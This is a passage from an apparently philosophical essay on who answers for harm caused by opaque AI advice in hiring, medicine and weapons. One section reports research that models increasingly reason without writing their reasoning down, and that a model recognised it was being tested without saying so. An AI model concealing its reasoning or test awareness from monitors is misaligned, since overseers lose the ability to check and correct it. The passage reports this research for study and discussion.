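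Kiener agrees that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty, at least when the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully take it. Walking away in such a case could humiliate the victim. He cites Adam Smith, who called it "the highest brutality" to offer no apology or atonement for such harm.

Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, argues that Enoch often adds an unnecessary step. In one of his examples, Alex's teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery. Alex brought her up well and had nothing to do with the crime. If he ignores the people she injured, his mistake on Enoch's view is failing to take on a duty to apologise to them and help them. Goetze thinks his mistake is failing to apologise and help. If so, Alex had those duties all along and did not need an act of will to acquire them.

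Enoch objects to this. Suppose Williams's lorry driver injures the child rather than killing him, and that he ought to visit the hospital several times. One such driver never goes, and another goes once and never returns. Enoch says the first failed to take responsibility, whereas the second took it and then failed to live up to it. He argues that this difference disappears if both had the same duty from the beginning.

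Goetze replies that one driver did none of what he owed and the other did part of it. That seems enough to distinguish them. If the second driver also let the child down in a way that the first did not, it is probably because his visit led the child to expect another. We need no special power to explain why it is wrong to disappoint an expectation that one has encouraged.

Goetze does not reject Enoch's view altogether. He thinks that it fits some cases, depending on how closely a person's identity and agency are connected to what happened. He calls this connection moral entanglement, and it comes in degrees:

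| Connection | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Very close | Alex told Betty to commit the robbery | He is at fault and should accept blame |
| Fairly close | Alex did not contribute to the robbery, but he is Betty's father | He already has a duty to do something for the victims |
| Weaker | A citizen who pays little attention to politics learns that her country is fighting an unjust war | She may have a duty to take on new obligations, as Enoch suggests |
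| Minimal | An expatriate with few remaining ties to that country learns the same thing | She may have no duty to do anything |

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies the same idea to autonomous systems. Computing professionals are not blameworthy for all the harm their systems do, but they are entangled with those systems, as parents are with a child who pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. Everyone would expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and would think badly of them if they only scolded the child as a bystander might. Just as it is unclear how far the child's behaviour is the parents' doing, it is unclear where an engineer's agency ends and her system's behaviour begins. Goetze argues that strong entanglements create duties to take responsibility, while weak ones only give people some reason to do so.

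The strength of the entanglement depends partly on how important the connection is to the person's identity, which is an awkward test. Suppose two engineers did the same work on the overdose software, one because she loves her job and the other only to pay the rent. It would be odd if the second owed the patient less because she cared less about her job. Goetze can reply that what matters is how we are, in Enoch's words, "morally required to think of ourselves", and that both women should think of themselves as having built the software. But then what they did seems to matter more than who they feel they are, and Kiener's measures of proximity and relevance express this more directly.

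A test based on identity can also lead people to demand too much. Goetze mentions the expectation, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that Muslims in general should answer for what a few extremists had done, and he regards such demands as overreach. *Responsibility beyond Control*, which argues that people can take responsibility for future matters they don't control, also asks whether they can take on too much. A nurse who felt she had to answer for every wrong score in the hospital would be taking on too much, and she could help patients more by passing their questions to someone who could deal with them.

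### Dividing the work

Many people contribute to a decision based on AI advice, so it may be unfair to expect one of them to answer for it alone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) suggests dividing the answerability among them. In its example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks that a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He defers to the system, perhaps after disagreeing with it several times before and being wrong, and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

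Lang and colleagues believe that the radiologist is not to blame for the part of this that falls into a responsibility gap. They want the people involved to take responsibility for it voluntarily, which they call responsibilization, a term they take from Danaher. They distinguish four gaps and assign each to the people whose ordinary work is closest to it:

| Gap | What someone needs to do | Who should take it on |
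|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee where the system will make mistakes and prevent harm | Developers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Tell patients and families how the system reached its recommendation | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for the harm and make amends | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Corrective | Prevent the same mistake from happening again | Developers and their companies |

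Giving people definite tasks is an advantage, because it is easy to share responsibility so widely that nobody does anything. The hospital might help the family with its financial losses, while the company studies the error to improve the system.

The explanatory task is the hardest to assign, because clinicians are the right people to talk to patients but cannot explain what an opaque system did. Lang and colleagues offer a sample apology in which a radiologist explains his own decision rather than what the system did. He says that he relied on technology that "rarely makes mistakes", that he did not recommend a biopsy, and that this caused grave harm. He adds that he was responsible for the patient's health and is sorry to have failed.

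They also suggest that a person can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault", even if she does not believe it. This goes too far, because if the radiologist was not at fault, he would be telling the family something false, and they might stop looking for the real cause. He can instead truthfully say that he relied on the system, that it was wrong, and that he will answer their questions.

Lang and colleagues describe his choice between speaking and saying nothing as "forced supererogation", an idea they borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act is a good act that goes beyond duty, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. People who don't perform such acts usually do nothing wrong. In a forced case, though, a person can only do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong, although nobody should blame her for the wrong.

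They think refusing accountability would be wrong because everyone involved chose to use a system they knew they would not understand. The hospital could have relied on its radiologists alone, but then it would have kept their biases and mistakes. Either choice leaves people ignorant of something, and they should accept the consequences of the one they made.

It is hard to see why refusing would be blameless. If the radiologist knows it is wrong to ignore the family and nothing prevents him from speaking to them, he has no excuse for his silence and would be to blame for it, though still not for the misdiagnosis. It would be simpler to say that he has an ordinary duty to answer because he decided to rely on the system. He might still deserve praise for answering well, or for answering when it required sacrifice.

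A clinician who apologizes could face a lawsuit, since a family may take the apology as an admission of wrongdoing. Lang and colleagues reply that if the system reduces medical errors, clinicians as a group may be no worse off. This will not reassure an individual radiologist whose apology becomes evidence in court. A hospital that wants its staff to answer openly would have to promise to support them when they do.

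If the work is divided, the hospital may also send the family to the company, and the company may send them back. Someone has to make sure they get answers. One person could take responsibility for the whole case, tell the family what she knows and find out the rest for them.

### Responsibility that everyone shares

Buddeberg argues for a much wider kind of sharing, in which responsibility is a practice of justifying what we do to those it affects, and everyone takes part. She draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Young held that people whose actions contribute to an unjust social process share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them is to blame, and that how much each person should do depends partly on their position and power to act.

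Young's main example was sweatshops. Buddeberg compares sweatshops to the working conditions of people who prepare data for AI systems, often in East Africa and South-East Asia, on short contracts and for very low pay. The companies that hire them share responsibility for these conditions, and so do the systems' users and the citizens of countries that could regulate them. Even the workers share it, without being at fault, because they know the conditions well and have strong reasons to change them.

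On Buddeberg's view, everyone already has some responsibility, so nobody needs to take it by an act of will. This responsibility consists mainly in questioning how people develop and use AI, whether this is just, and whether the rules governing it are good enough. Buddeberg does not mean it to replace the responsibility of particular people for particular actions.

Shared responsibility could not replace a doctor's individual responsibility for the patient who spent weeks in pain. He wants to ask someone about his score, and it would not help to hear that everyone is responsible, himself included. But a doctor who offers to answer for one refusal cannot settle whether hospitals should use opaque risk scores at all, or who should have to answer when the scores are wrong. Apel held that people are jointly responsible for making sure that someone is assigned such tasks. If a hospital uses the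 software and nobody has the job of answering for it, the doctor can step in for one patient, but legislators, managers and voters share responsibility for making sure the next patient does not have to depend on a volunteer.

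## Can someone answer for a recommendation she cannot explain?

A doctor who agrees to answer for an opaque score can tell her patient why she trusted it, but not why it was high. Baum and colleagues think this is often not enough for blameworthiness. On their view, a person who acts on a system's advice may be blameworthy for what she does only if she had an explanation of the advice available when she acted. If they are right, a person can sincerely accept accountability for an unexplained recommendation and still leave the culpability gap open.

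### Rejecting April and discriminating against her

Their argument uses Herbert, the personnel manager, and April, the applicant whom the software ranks low because she is a Black woman. This time Herbert makes the decision himself. He chose applicants competently before his company bought the software, and he now uses its recommendations as one source of advice. The software is accredited, so he has good reason to think it is unbiased. It recommends excluding April without giving reasons, and Herbert excludes her.

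Baum and colleagues use an idea from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that one action can fit several descriptions, to decide what Herbert is responsible for. John pressed what he thought was a light switch, which started Mary's treadmill and injured her. Pressing the button and injuring Mary were the same action, but he was responsible for pressing the button and not for injuring her, because he was in no position to know that he was injuring her.

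Applied to Herbert, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is directly responsible for an action under a description only if he was in a position to know that the description applied.
2. Herbert knew that he was rejecting April.
3. Without an explanation of the advice, he was in no position to know that he was discriminating against her.
4. His ignorance was not his own fault, because he had good reason to trust the software, so he is not indirectly responsible either.
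5. So he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

An explanation could change this. If it showed Herbert that the software had counted April's race against her, he would know that rejecting her on this basis was discrimination. It might instead list her university, her hobbies and her postcode. Herbert could then notice that the university is historically Black and her neighbourhood is mostly Black, and check how the software had rated similar applicants from elsewhere. Baum and colleagues admit that he might not notice. In that case, someone else may be to blame for not preparing him for the job.

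This part of the argument seems right, and it would hold even if Herbert had signed a form accepting accountability for the software's advice.

But the explanation would make him blameworthy only if he ignored it. If he read it and put April back on the list, there would be nothing to blame him for. April would probably prefer being back on the list to having someone to resent, so an explanation is valuable mainly because it may prevent the wrong.

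Herbert's decision can also be described as acting on advice he could not check, from a kind of software he knew might have hidden biases. He was in a position to know he was doing this, and Baum and colleagues leave open exactly which descriptions of an act matter. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires only a general awareness of danger, and by that standard he knew enough to be responsible for risking discrimination. Whether he deserves blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and April can ask him to defend taking it.

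### A disagreement he cannot settle

Baum and colleagues make another argument about cases where Herbert has already formed his own opinion. Suppose he reads the ten best applications and puts April's among the top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, and she has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The software does not rank her in its top three.

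The software may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert had not considered. Without an explanation he cannot tell which is true, so Baum and colleagues think his decision will be arbitrary. It would be just as arbitrary if he wanted to sabotage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, because he would not know whether keeping April or dropping her would do more damage. Since he cannot direct his decision towards any goal, they conclude that he is not directly responsible for it.

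This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a human in the loop to take responsibility for unexplained advice:

- If the software agrees with Herbert, or he has conclusive reasons of his own, its advice is pointless.
- If the software disagrees with him and his reasons are not conclusive, its advice leaves him unable to make a well-founded decision, which undermines his responsibility.

Herbert has good reason to be more confident when the software agrees with him, so it is an exaggeration to call agreement pointless. Suppose that he and the software each judge correctly 80% of the time whether an applicant is suitable, and that their mistakes are independent. They will both be right about 64% of applicants and both be wrong about 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). The real gain would probably be smaller, because Herbert and the software read the same applications,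 and the software may have learned from the decisions of managers like him.

The same figures support what Baum and colleagues say about disagreement. Herbert alone is right about 16% of applicants and the software alone is right about another 16%, so when they disagree he would do just as well by tossing a coin. If the software were right 90% of the time and Herbert still 80%, the software alone would be right about 18% of applicants and Herbert alone about 8%. The software would then be right in 69% of their disagreements, so deferring to it would not be arbitrary, even without an explanation.

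Herbert may not need to know who is right, either. If he interviews April and the software was correct, he has wasted an hour. If he drops her and the software was wrong, the company loses a good manager and April may suffer discrimination. This difference is a good reason to interview her. The doctor with the overdose score has no comparably safe choice, because both of her options could do serious harm.

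### Relying on a good record

Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement by comparing his track record with the software's. They reply that the two records are often equally good, and that for some tasks a track record is hard to establish. So the strength of their argument depends on how often people can get good evidence that a system is reliable.

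Doctors have long relied on such evidence when they had no explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends systems that people can understand, but first sets out the opposing case, which draws heavily on the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk.

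Explanations can also be false. For many years surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, because a theory of the disease implied that this would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. A surgeon who cited it could have given her patient a clear reason for an operation that did needless harm.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Several kinds of evidence could show that it is reliable:

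- Its developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Tests show that its results do not depend on some quirk of the model.
- Earlier systems built and used in similar ways have succeeded.
- Experts in the field have evaluated and approved it.

A doctor can have all this evidence without knowing how the system arrived at a particular dose. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can be accountable for using such systems without fully understanding them, just as they are for using MRI scanners. This comes close to the proposal that a person accept accountability for advice no one can explain. But Durán and Jongsma base doctors' accountability on their having enough control and understanding to use the system properly, so a doctor who lacked these could not make up for it by volunteering to be accountable.

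The comparison with a scanner is only partly convincing. A radiologist may know little about the physics of magnetic resonance, but she can look at the image and compare it with the patient's symptoms. An overdose score gives the doctor a conclusion without showing her the evidence behind it.

Durán and Jongsma also insist that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately as a precaution, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The system's reliability does not settle which of them is right, so a doctor who gives the antibiotics has to defend that choice herself. Benjamin Lang (2021), in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, agrees that blind deference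 to such systems would be irresponsible. He takes them seriously, though, and cites Google software for reading mammograms that produced 9.4% fewer false negatives and 5.7% fewer false positives than American radiologists.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. Strong evidence that a score is reliable is a justification in this sense, provided the evidence applies to the patient in front of the doctor.

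### Where a record runs out

A system can be very accurate overall and still be wrong about most members of a small group. Suppose the hiring software assesses 10,000 applicants and makes 300 mistakes, an error rate of 3%. Fifty of the applicants belong to a minority, and the software is wrong about 30 of them. Its error rate is 60% for the minority and 2.7% for everyone else. Herbert could truthfully tell one of those 30 people that the software is right 97% of the time, but that would be a poor answer because the software is wrong about most applicants in that person's group.

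Bias in the software may go unnoticed. Baum and colleagues point out that developers often cannot test for it because they have no data on, for example, applicants' sexual orientation. They also imagine software that is the least biased anyone could design but still disadvantages Black queer women from poor backgrounds.

For some tasks, nobody learns whether the decision was right. If Herbert rejects April, he will not find out how well she would have done the job. A patient who never gets an opioid cannot overdose on it, so every refusal looks like a success. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, give the example of a surgeon who removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous. It is hard to tell that the operation was unnecessary. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, not the evidence Durán and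 Jongsma rely on.

A record can also be good for one purpose and useless for another. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die. This was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who took the low score as a reason to send a patient with asthma home would have put that patient in great danger. The network was good at predicting who would die under the usual treatment, but that didn't make it a good guide to who needed treatment.

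Even a relevant record can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood where a toxic factory causes severe cancers, and a system learns that an unclear scan from there probably means a serious cancer. Five years after the factory closes, the system still classifies unclear scans this way, and patients have operations they do not need. The way aspirin works, by contrast, does not change from year to year. A record from one hospital may also not apply at another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

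An explanation might help with some of these problems. If a doctor saw that the patient's postcode had decided the recommendation, she could ask whether the factory was still open. But regular checks of the system's error rate in each neighbourhood would also reveal the problem, without any explanation. Someone who relies on the system's record instead of an explanation therefore has to know which cases the record covers and how old it is.

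No record can show that a system's values are right. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain, and a patient who cannot see this assumption cannot object to it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should rank several suitable treatments, so that the doctor can discuss the risks with the patient, who can then choose. This is a good suggestion, but the system still needs a standard to rank the treatments by. The developers can at least tell doctors what they designed the system to achieve, even if no one can follow its calculations.

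### Accepting a system through ignorance

Good evidence about a system is of little use to someone who does not know the evidence exists or cannot understand it. Loi and Spielkamp describe what they call automation acceptance through ignorance, in which people rely on a system without understanding enough of what it does and why. In one of their examples, a man with badly mistaken ideas about his ideal partner joins a dating app. He signs a consent form he does not understand, which enters him in an experiment where the app gives him the match its own algorithm rates worst. She is nothing like the woman he asked for, but she becomes his first partner. The result is good, but he did not control it, because he would have turned her down if he had known how the app chose her.

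Loi and Spielkamp apply the same idea to the badly trained personnel officer whose honest reasons nobody should accept. They add that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability either.

Neither she nor Herbert can explain a ranking. But Herbert has good evidence that his software is suitable for the job, while she is mistaken about hers. A detailed explanation of how it works would probably not help her, because she lacks the training to understand it. It would be more useful to tell her that the software was not meant for this kind of post.

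Rejected applicants may be entitled to question the officer but not the managers who failed to train her and urged her to use the software in every case. If she also volunteers to answer for its rankings, the managers may avoid questions even more easily, and the applicants will be talking to the person who knows least.

Government officials may not be able to defend software just by pointing to its good results. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company that supplies software for important decisions about citizens. Its chief executive builds in ethical and economic principles that are sounder than the ones officials asked for, and the community is better off as a result. But the officials do not know which principles they are applying, so they cannot account for them to the public. Some theories of democracy treat this kind of accountability as essential to self-government, whether or not it improves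 decisions.

### What a useful explanation would contain

Baum and colleagues want systems to give reason explanations, which name the considerations behind a recommendation. These considerations may be mistaken and still explain it, just as someone might eat spinach because she falsely believes it is a good source of iron. Herbert likewise needs to know what actually led the software to reject April, because that is where he will find any mistake it made. Baum and colleagues count information as a reason if it plays the right role in producing the recommendation, whether or not the software is aware of it.

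A reason explanation would help Herbert find the source of a disagreement. He and the software may have different facts. If the software's data show that April has less experience than the other applicants, and he thought she had more, he can check. Or they may have the same facts but weigh them differently. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software therefore disregards her degree and treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, thinks that her rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Once he sees how the software weighed the bribe, he can knowingly change his mind or overrule the software.

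Herbert would learn less from a counterfactual explanation. It describes what would have changed the result, for example that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. He could not tell from this whether the software only disregarded her degree or also counted the bribe against her.

Nobody can simply read reasons like these off a neural network, and Baum and colleagues accept that some networks may contain nothing that corresponds to reasoning. They suggest approximating the reasoning instead. For example, a method called LIME builds a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases, and uses it to identify the features that mattered most. If a program turned out to have labelled an animal a wolf because of snow in the picture, anyone could see that something was wrong.

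### Explanations that mislead

An explanation constructed after the fact may be untrue. Durán and Jongsma object that a simpler model cannot make the original transparent unless there is reason to believe it represents the original correctly, and that the simpler model is itself opaque. Their objection is a little too strong, because researchers can test whether the two models give the same results. But two models can give the same results for different reasons, and Herbert needs to know the original model's reasons.

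True explanations can also leave out too much. Hatherley and colleagues describe a tool that highlights the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a system's classification of the patient as high risk. Suppose the doctor has already looked at those parts and thinks they are harmless. The highlighting gives her little reason to change her mind, so she still cannot settle the disagreement.

A false explanation could be worse for April than none. If Herbert were told that the software had marked her down for changing jobs too often, when it had really done so because of her race, he could reject her with a clear conscience and pass on the false reason in good faith. He would be no more blameworthy than before, and she would be less likely to suspect discrimination.

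Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations will direct blame at the wrong targets. People often blame someone for the reasons behind an action, so a system that gives reasons may seem a fitting target, and its developers may be overlooked. In one study, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But it is less clear that explanations would increase this blame. In the delivery-robot experiment that Danaher cites, people blamed the robot less when it explained its actions.

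Lima and colleagues also fear that explanations will shift blame to the people a system evaluates. Suppose April reads in the software's explanation that she would have made the shortlist with two more years of experience. This suggests that she controlled the outcome, though she may have had no real chance to change it. The company could then treat the rejection as her fault. This seems the more serious danger, because it does not depend on anyone mistaking software for a person.

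To avoid these problems, Lima and colleagues recommend using a system simple enough to understand from the start, such as a formula with a few familiar variables. Hatherley and colleagues argue that such a system could help patients more than a more accurate opaque one, because a system's benefits depend on how doctors use it, and they may ignore advice they do not understand. They cite a study in which some users wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas for a pathologist to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate.

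That is plausible for a tool that directs a doctor's attention. It is harder to justify giving a patient in pain a less accurate risk score because his doctor finds it easier to follow. The doctor would have to catch enough of the score's extra mistakes to make up for its lower accuracy, and experiments would have to test whether doctors do this.

### What current models can explain

Large language models can give their reasons in ordinary English, which looks much like what Baum and colleagues want, but a model can leave out whatever actually determined its answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,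 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down its working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability could presumably also compare job applicants without writing down why it chose one over another. The tests do not show how often this happens in hiring or medicine, but they are a reason not to assume that a model's stated reasons are complete.

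Researchers can also study what happens inside a model. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Anyone who accepts accountability for a model's advice today should not count on getting a full explanation later.

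However, partial explanations are improving. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured something real.

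The training rewards close reconstructions and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description may still be misleading. But the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on another method, which identifies concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning.

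Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions can mention things a model has inferred about a user, such as gender. If Herbert's software used a language model, a similar tool might show that the model had inferred April's gender from her application. That would not prove that her gender lowered her ranking, because a model can represent a fact without using it. An investigator could test whether it did by changing the details that revealed her gender and running the application again.

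Herbert is unlikely to have such tools at his desk, since they require specialists and access to the inside of the model. They would be more useful months later, when April asks what happened. Nothing anyone discovers then can make Herbert blameworthy for discrimination he could not have detected at the time. But he can still owe April an answer he does not yet have. If he kept her application and the software's output, he can ask the developer to investigate. He should tell her what they find, even if it is only that nobody can say why the software ranked her low.

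## How do the stakes change what a person may accept?

Herbert may have to tell April that nobody knows why the software ranked her low. She would hardly care if it had only suggested a dull film, but her family would care a great deal if it had chosen a drug dose that killed her. This suggests a compromise in which a person may accept accountability for advice they cannot explain when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Accepting accountability here means agreeing in advance to answer for any harm and, on some proposals, to take the blame for it.

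The compromise is appealing, and laws that classify uses of AI by risk are based on a similar idea. But people mean several things by "high risk", and refusing to use a system can also be risky.

### What makes a risk high

People may call a risk high because the harm would be severe, likely, or irreversible. They may also mean that the harm would fall on someone other than the person taking the risk, or that whoever bears the risk never agreed to it.

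A risk can be high in one of these ways and low in another. A mountaineer may have a serious chance of dying, but she chose to climb and is mainly risking her own life. A loud party is almost certain to disturb the neighbours, who never agreed to it, but they can catch up on sleep the next night.

Suppose three organisations each use a tool that gives no reasons, and one person in each has agreed to answer for its mistakes:

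| Tool | Uses | Failure rate | Result | What the person can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film service | 1,000,000 suggestions | 5% | 50,000 bad suggestions | Almost everything, with an apology or a refund |
| Hiring tool | 1,000 applicants | 2% | 20 wrongful rejections | Some of it, if she finds the mistakes before the jobs are filled |
| Dosing tool | 10,000 doses | 0.1% | 10 deaths | Not the deaths, though she can help the families and protect later patients |

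Whether a person may accept accountability depends on how badly an error can harm each individual, as well as on the probability of error and the total harm. A film suggestion is 50 times as likely to go wrong as a dose, but it would be absurd to accept accountability for the dosing tool before the film service on that basis. If each bad suggestion wastes two hours, viewers lose 100,000 hours in total, or more than eleven years. But each viewer loses only an evening, and none has a complaint like that of a dead patient's family.

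A person can easily accept accountability for the film recommendation service, but they have little to answer for, because viewers can see for themselves that a film is bad and turn it off. There may be exceptions, such as when the service recommends a film about suicide to someone whose brother has just killed himself, and the accountable person should look for such cases.

Her counterpart at the hiring company can do more good. Missing out on a job can change someone's life, but an employer can often correct a wrongful rejection if it finds out in time. Neither she nor the applicants know which 20 rejections were wrong. If the tool rejected 800 people, she could reread all their applications in about 67 hours, at five minutes each. She would miss some mistakes but probably find others. If her employer won't give her the time, she should not promise to correct the tool's mistakes.

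The person at the hospital cannot make such a promise. She can tell the families what she knows, make sure they receive compensation, and withdraw or change the tool. The compromise therefore seems right about her, though considering what would happen without the tool may cast doubt on it.

### The cost of refusing

Suppose that doctors working without the dosing tool would cause 30 deaths among the same 10,000 patients. Refusing to use the tool would then lead to 20 more deaths. Someone who thinks the stakes are too high to rely on unexplained advice has to explain why it is acceptable to rely on the doctors instead.

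Insisting on an explanation could also lead to more deaths. Suppose a simpler tool gives its reasons but chooses a fatal dose for 15 patients. If the reasons help doctors catch six of those mistakes, nine patients die, which is fewer than with the opaque tool. If doctors catch only two, 13 die, which is more. High stakes make it more important to have an explanation that prevents mistakes, but they also make it worse to give up accuracy for one that doesn't.

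However, 20 lives saved is a net figure, so it doesn't show whether the tool makes anyone worse off. If the ten patients who die with the tool would have died anyway, nobody is worse off. If they would have lived without it, the tool saves 30 other patients but kills these ten. That may still be fair if nobody could have known beforehand who the ten would be, because the tool cuts each patient's risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, so each had good reason to want it.

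It would be unfair if the deaths were concentrated in a group that someone could have identified. Suppose 500 of the patients have kidney disease, and eight of the ten deaths are among them. Their risk with the tool is 1.6%, more than five times what it was with the doctors. If the hospital let doctors choose the doses for these 500 and used the tool for everyone else, it should expect about 3.5 deaths instead of ten, and nobody would face a higher risk than before the tool. Someone would have to check which patients are dying, but she could do that without knowing how the tool works.

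The rate of rare mistakes is also hard to measure. If the hospital tried the tool on 1,000 patients and none died, the true death rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is no better than the doctors' rate. The film service could estimate its failure rate in an afternoon by asking a few hundred viewers. So a good record is a weaker substitute for an explanation when mistakes are rare and fatal, because it takes much longer to establish.

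### Trivial stakes and no time

Baum and colleagues usually want a human in the loop who has an explanation, but allow exceptions when the stakes are very low or time is extremely short.

Their low-stakes example is also a film service. Its recommendations could be discriminatory, so having someone responsible for each one might be good in principle, but they think it would not be worth the effort.

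Baum and colleagues use a self-driving car as their example of time pressure. Suppose such cars are clearly safer than human drivers in some conditions and rarely get into danger. When one does, there is no time to hand control to a person, let alone explain the situation. Baum and colleagues think it may then be right to let the car stay in control, even though this leaves a responsibility gap.

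These exceptions don't quite support the compromise. Baum and colleagues are saying that it may sometimes be acceptable for nobody to be directly responsible, not that someone may accept accountability without an explanation. The exception for cars depends on the alternative being worse, as it was with the dosing tool. It cannot depend on low stakes, because cars kill people.

They refuse to make the same exception for lethal autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high for the advantages of full automation to outweigh the lack of anyone directly responsible. That claim needs more argument, since a car and a missile can kill the same number of people. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, the high stakes would seem to favour using it. If weapons are different, the reason must be something other than the size of the harm. One possible reason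 is that a pedestrian benefits from safer cars, while a civilian in a war zone may gain nothing from the enemy's weapons.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a version of the compromise for some autonomous weapons. They think people can close the responsibility gap by taking what they call a moral gambit. A person who takes it knows that the weapon may do something nobody predicted, but decides to design, develop or use it, hopes that nothing goes wrong, and accepts moral responsibility if something does.

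Their starting point is that a person is normally responsible for an effect only if four conditions hold:

- She intended it.
- Her decision caused it.
- She understood the consequences of her decision, their moral value, and the praise or blame that might follow.
- She had a choice.

They set the last condition aside because it raises questions about free will that have nothing to do with AI. The other three are hard to meet when a system is unpredictable. The cause is sometimes technical, as when a system misclassifies an image because of changes no human would notice, and sometimes lies in the system's surroundings. For example, an army can send a very reliable drone to map a network of tunnels and still not know what it will do there, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels.

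Taddeo and Blanchard also want responsibility to be "meaningful". It should fall on people whose intentions and decisions contributed to the result, and who had enough information to consider the alternatives. They should accept praise or blame personally, as a judgement of their own character, rather than as representatives of an army or a company.

They think it would be unfair to impose responsibility for unpredictable behaviour on anyone, so a person has to volunteer for it. Nobody can order her to take the gambit, and it cannot come with a job, as blank-check responsibility does in some versions. Before a particular operation, she accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon may do in it. She cannot take the gambit if she has no choice about using the weapon.

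A person who volunteers can no longer complain that someone else imposed the burden on her. But volunteering does not give her an intention she never had, or knowledge that nobody could have given her. Kiener's objection to blank checks therefore applies here too. Volunteering can make her answerable, but she is to blame only if she took the risk carelessly.

To help people gamble carefully, Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations. An army should:

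1. Buy systems that people can understand directly, rather than opaque ones that come with explanations.
2. Find out what makes it hard to predict how a weapon will identify, select and attack targets, and improve it.
3. Make sure that those who decide whether to use a weapon understand both the technology and the place where they will use it.
4. Give them prompt and accurate information about the weapon, including how its makers developed it and how the army bought it.
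5. Justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits and showing that it is necessary.
6. Take precautions against deaths, such as a remote off switch.
7. Set up a process for finding mistakes, assessing the damage and providing a remedy, without treating this as a substitute for individual praise or blame.
8. Audit the ethics of the weapons and of the procedures for buying and using them.

The recommendation to buy understandable systems limits how far the gambit applies to opaque advice. Like Durán and Jongsma, Taddeo and Blanchard distrust explanations of opaque models. They want people to take responsibility for systems they can understand but not predict. A chess player can understand the rules perfectly and still not know what will happen in the next ten moves. A doctor who receives an overdose score without reasons lacks that understanding, so the gambit does not justify relying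 on the score, even when the stakes are low.

### Gambling with other people's lives

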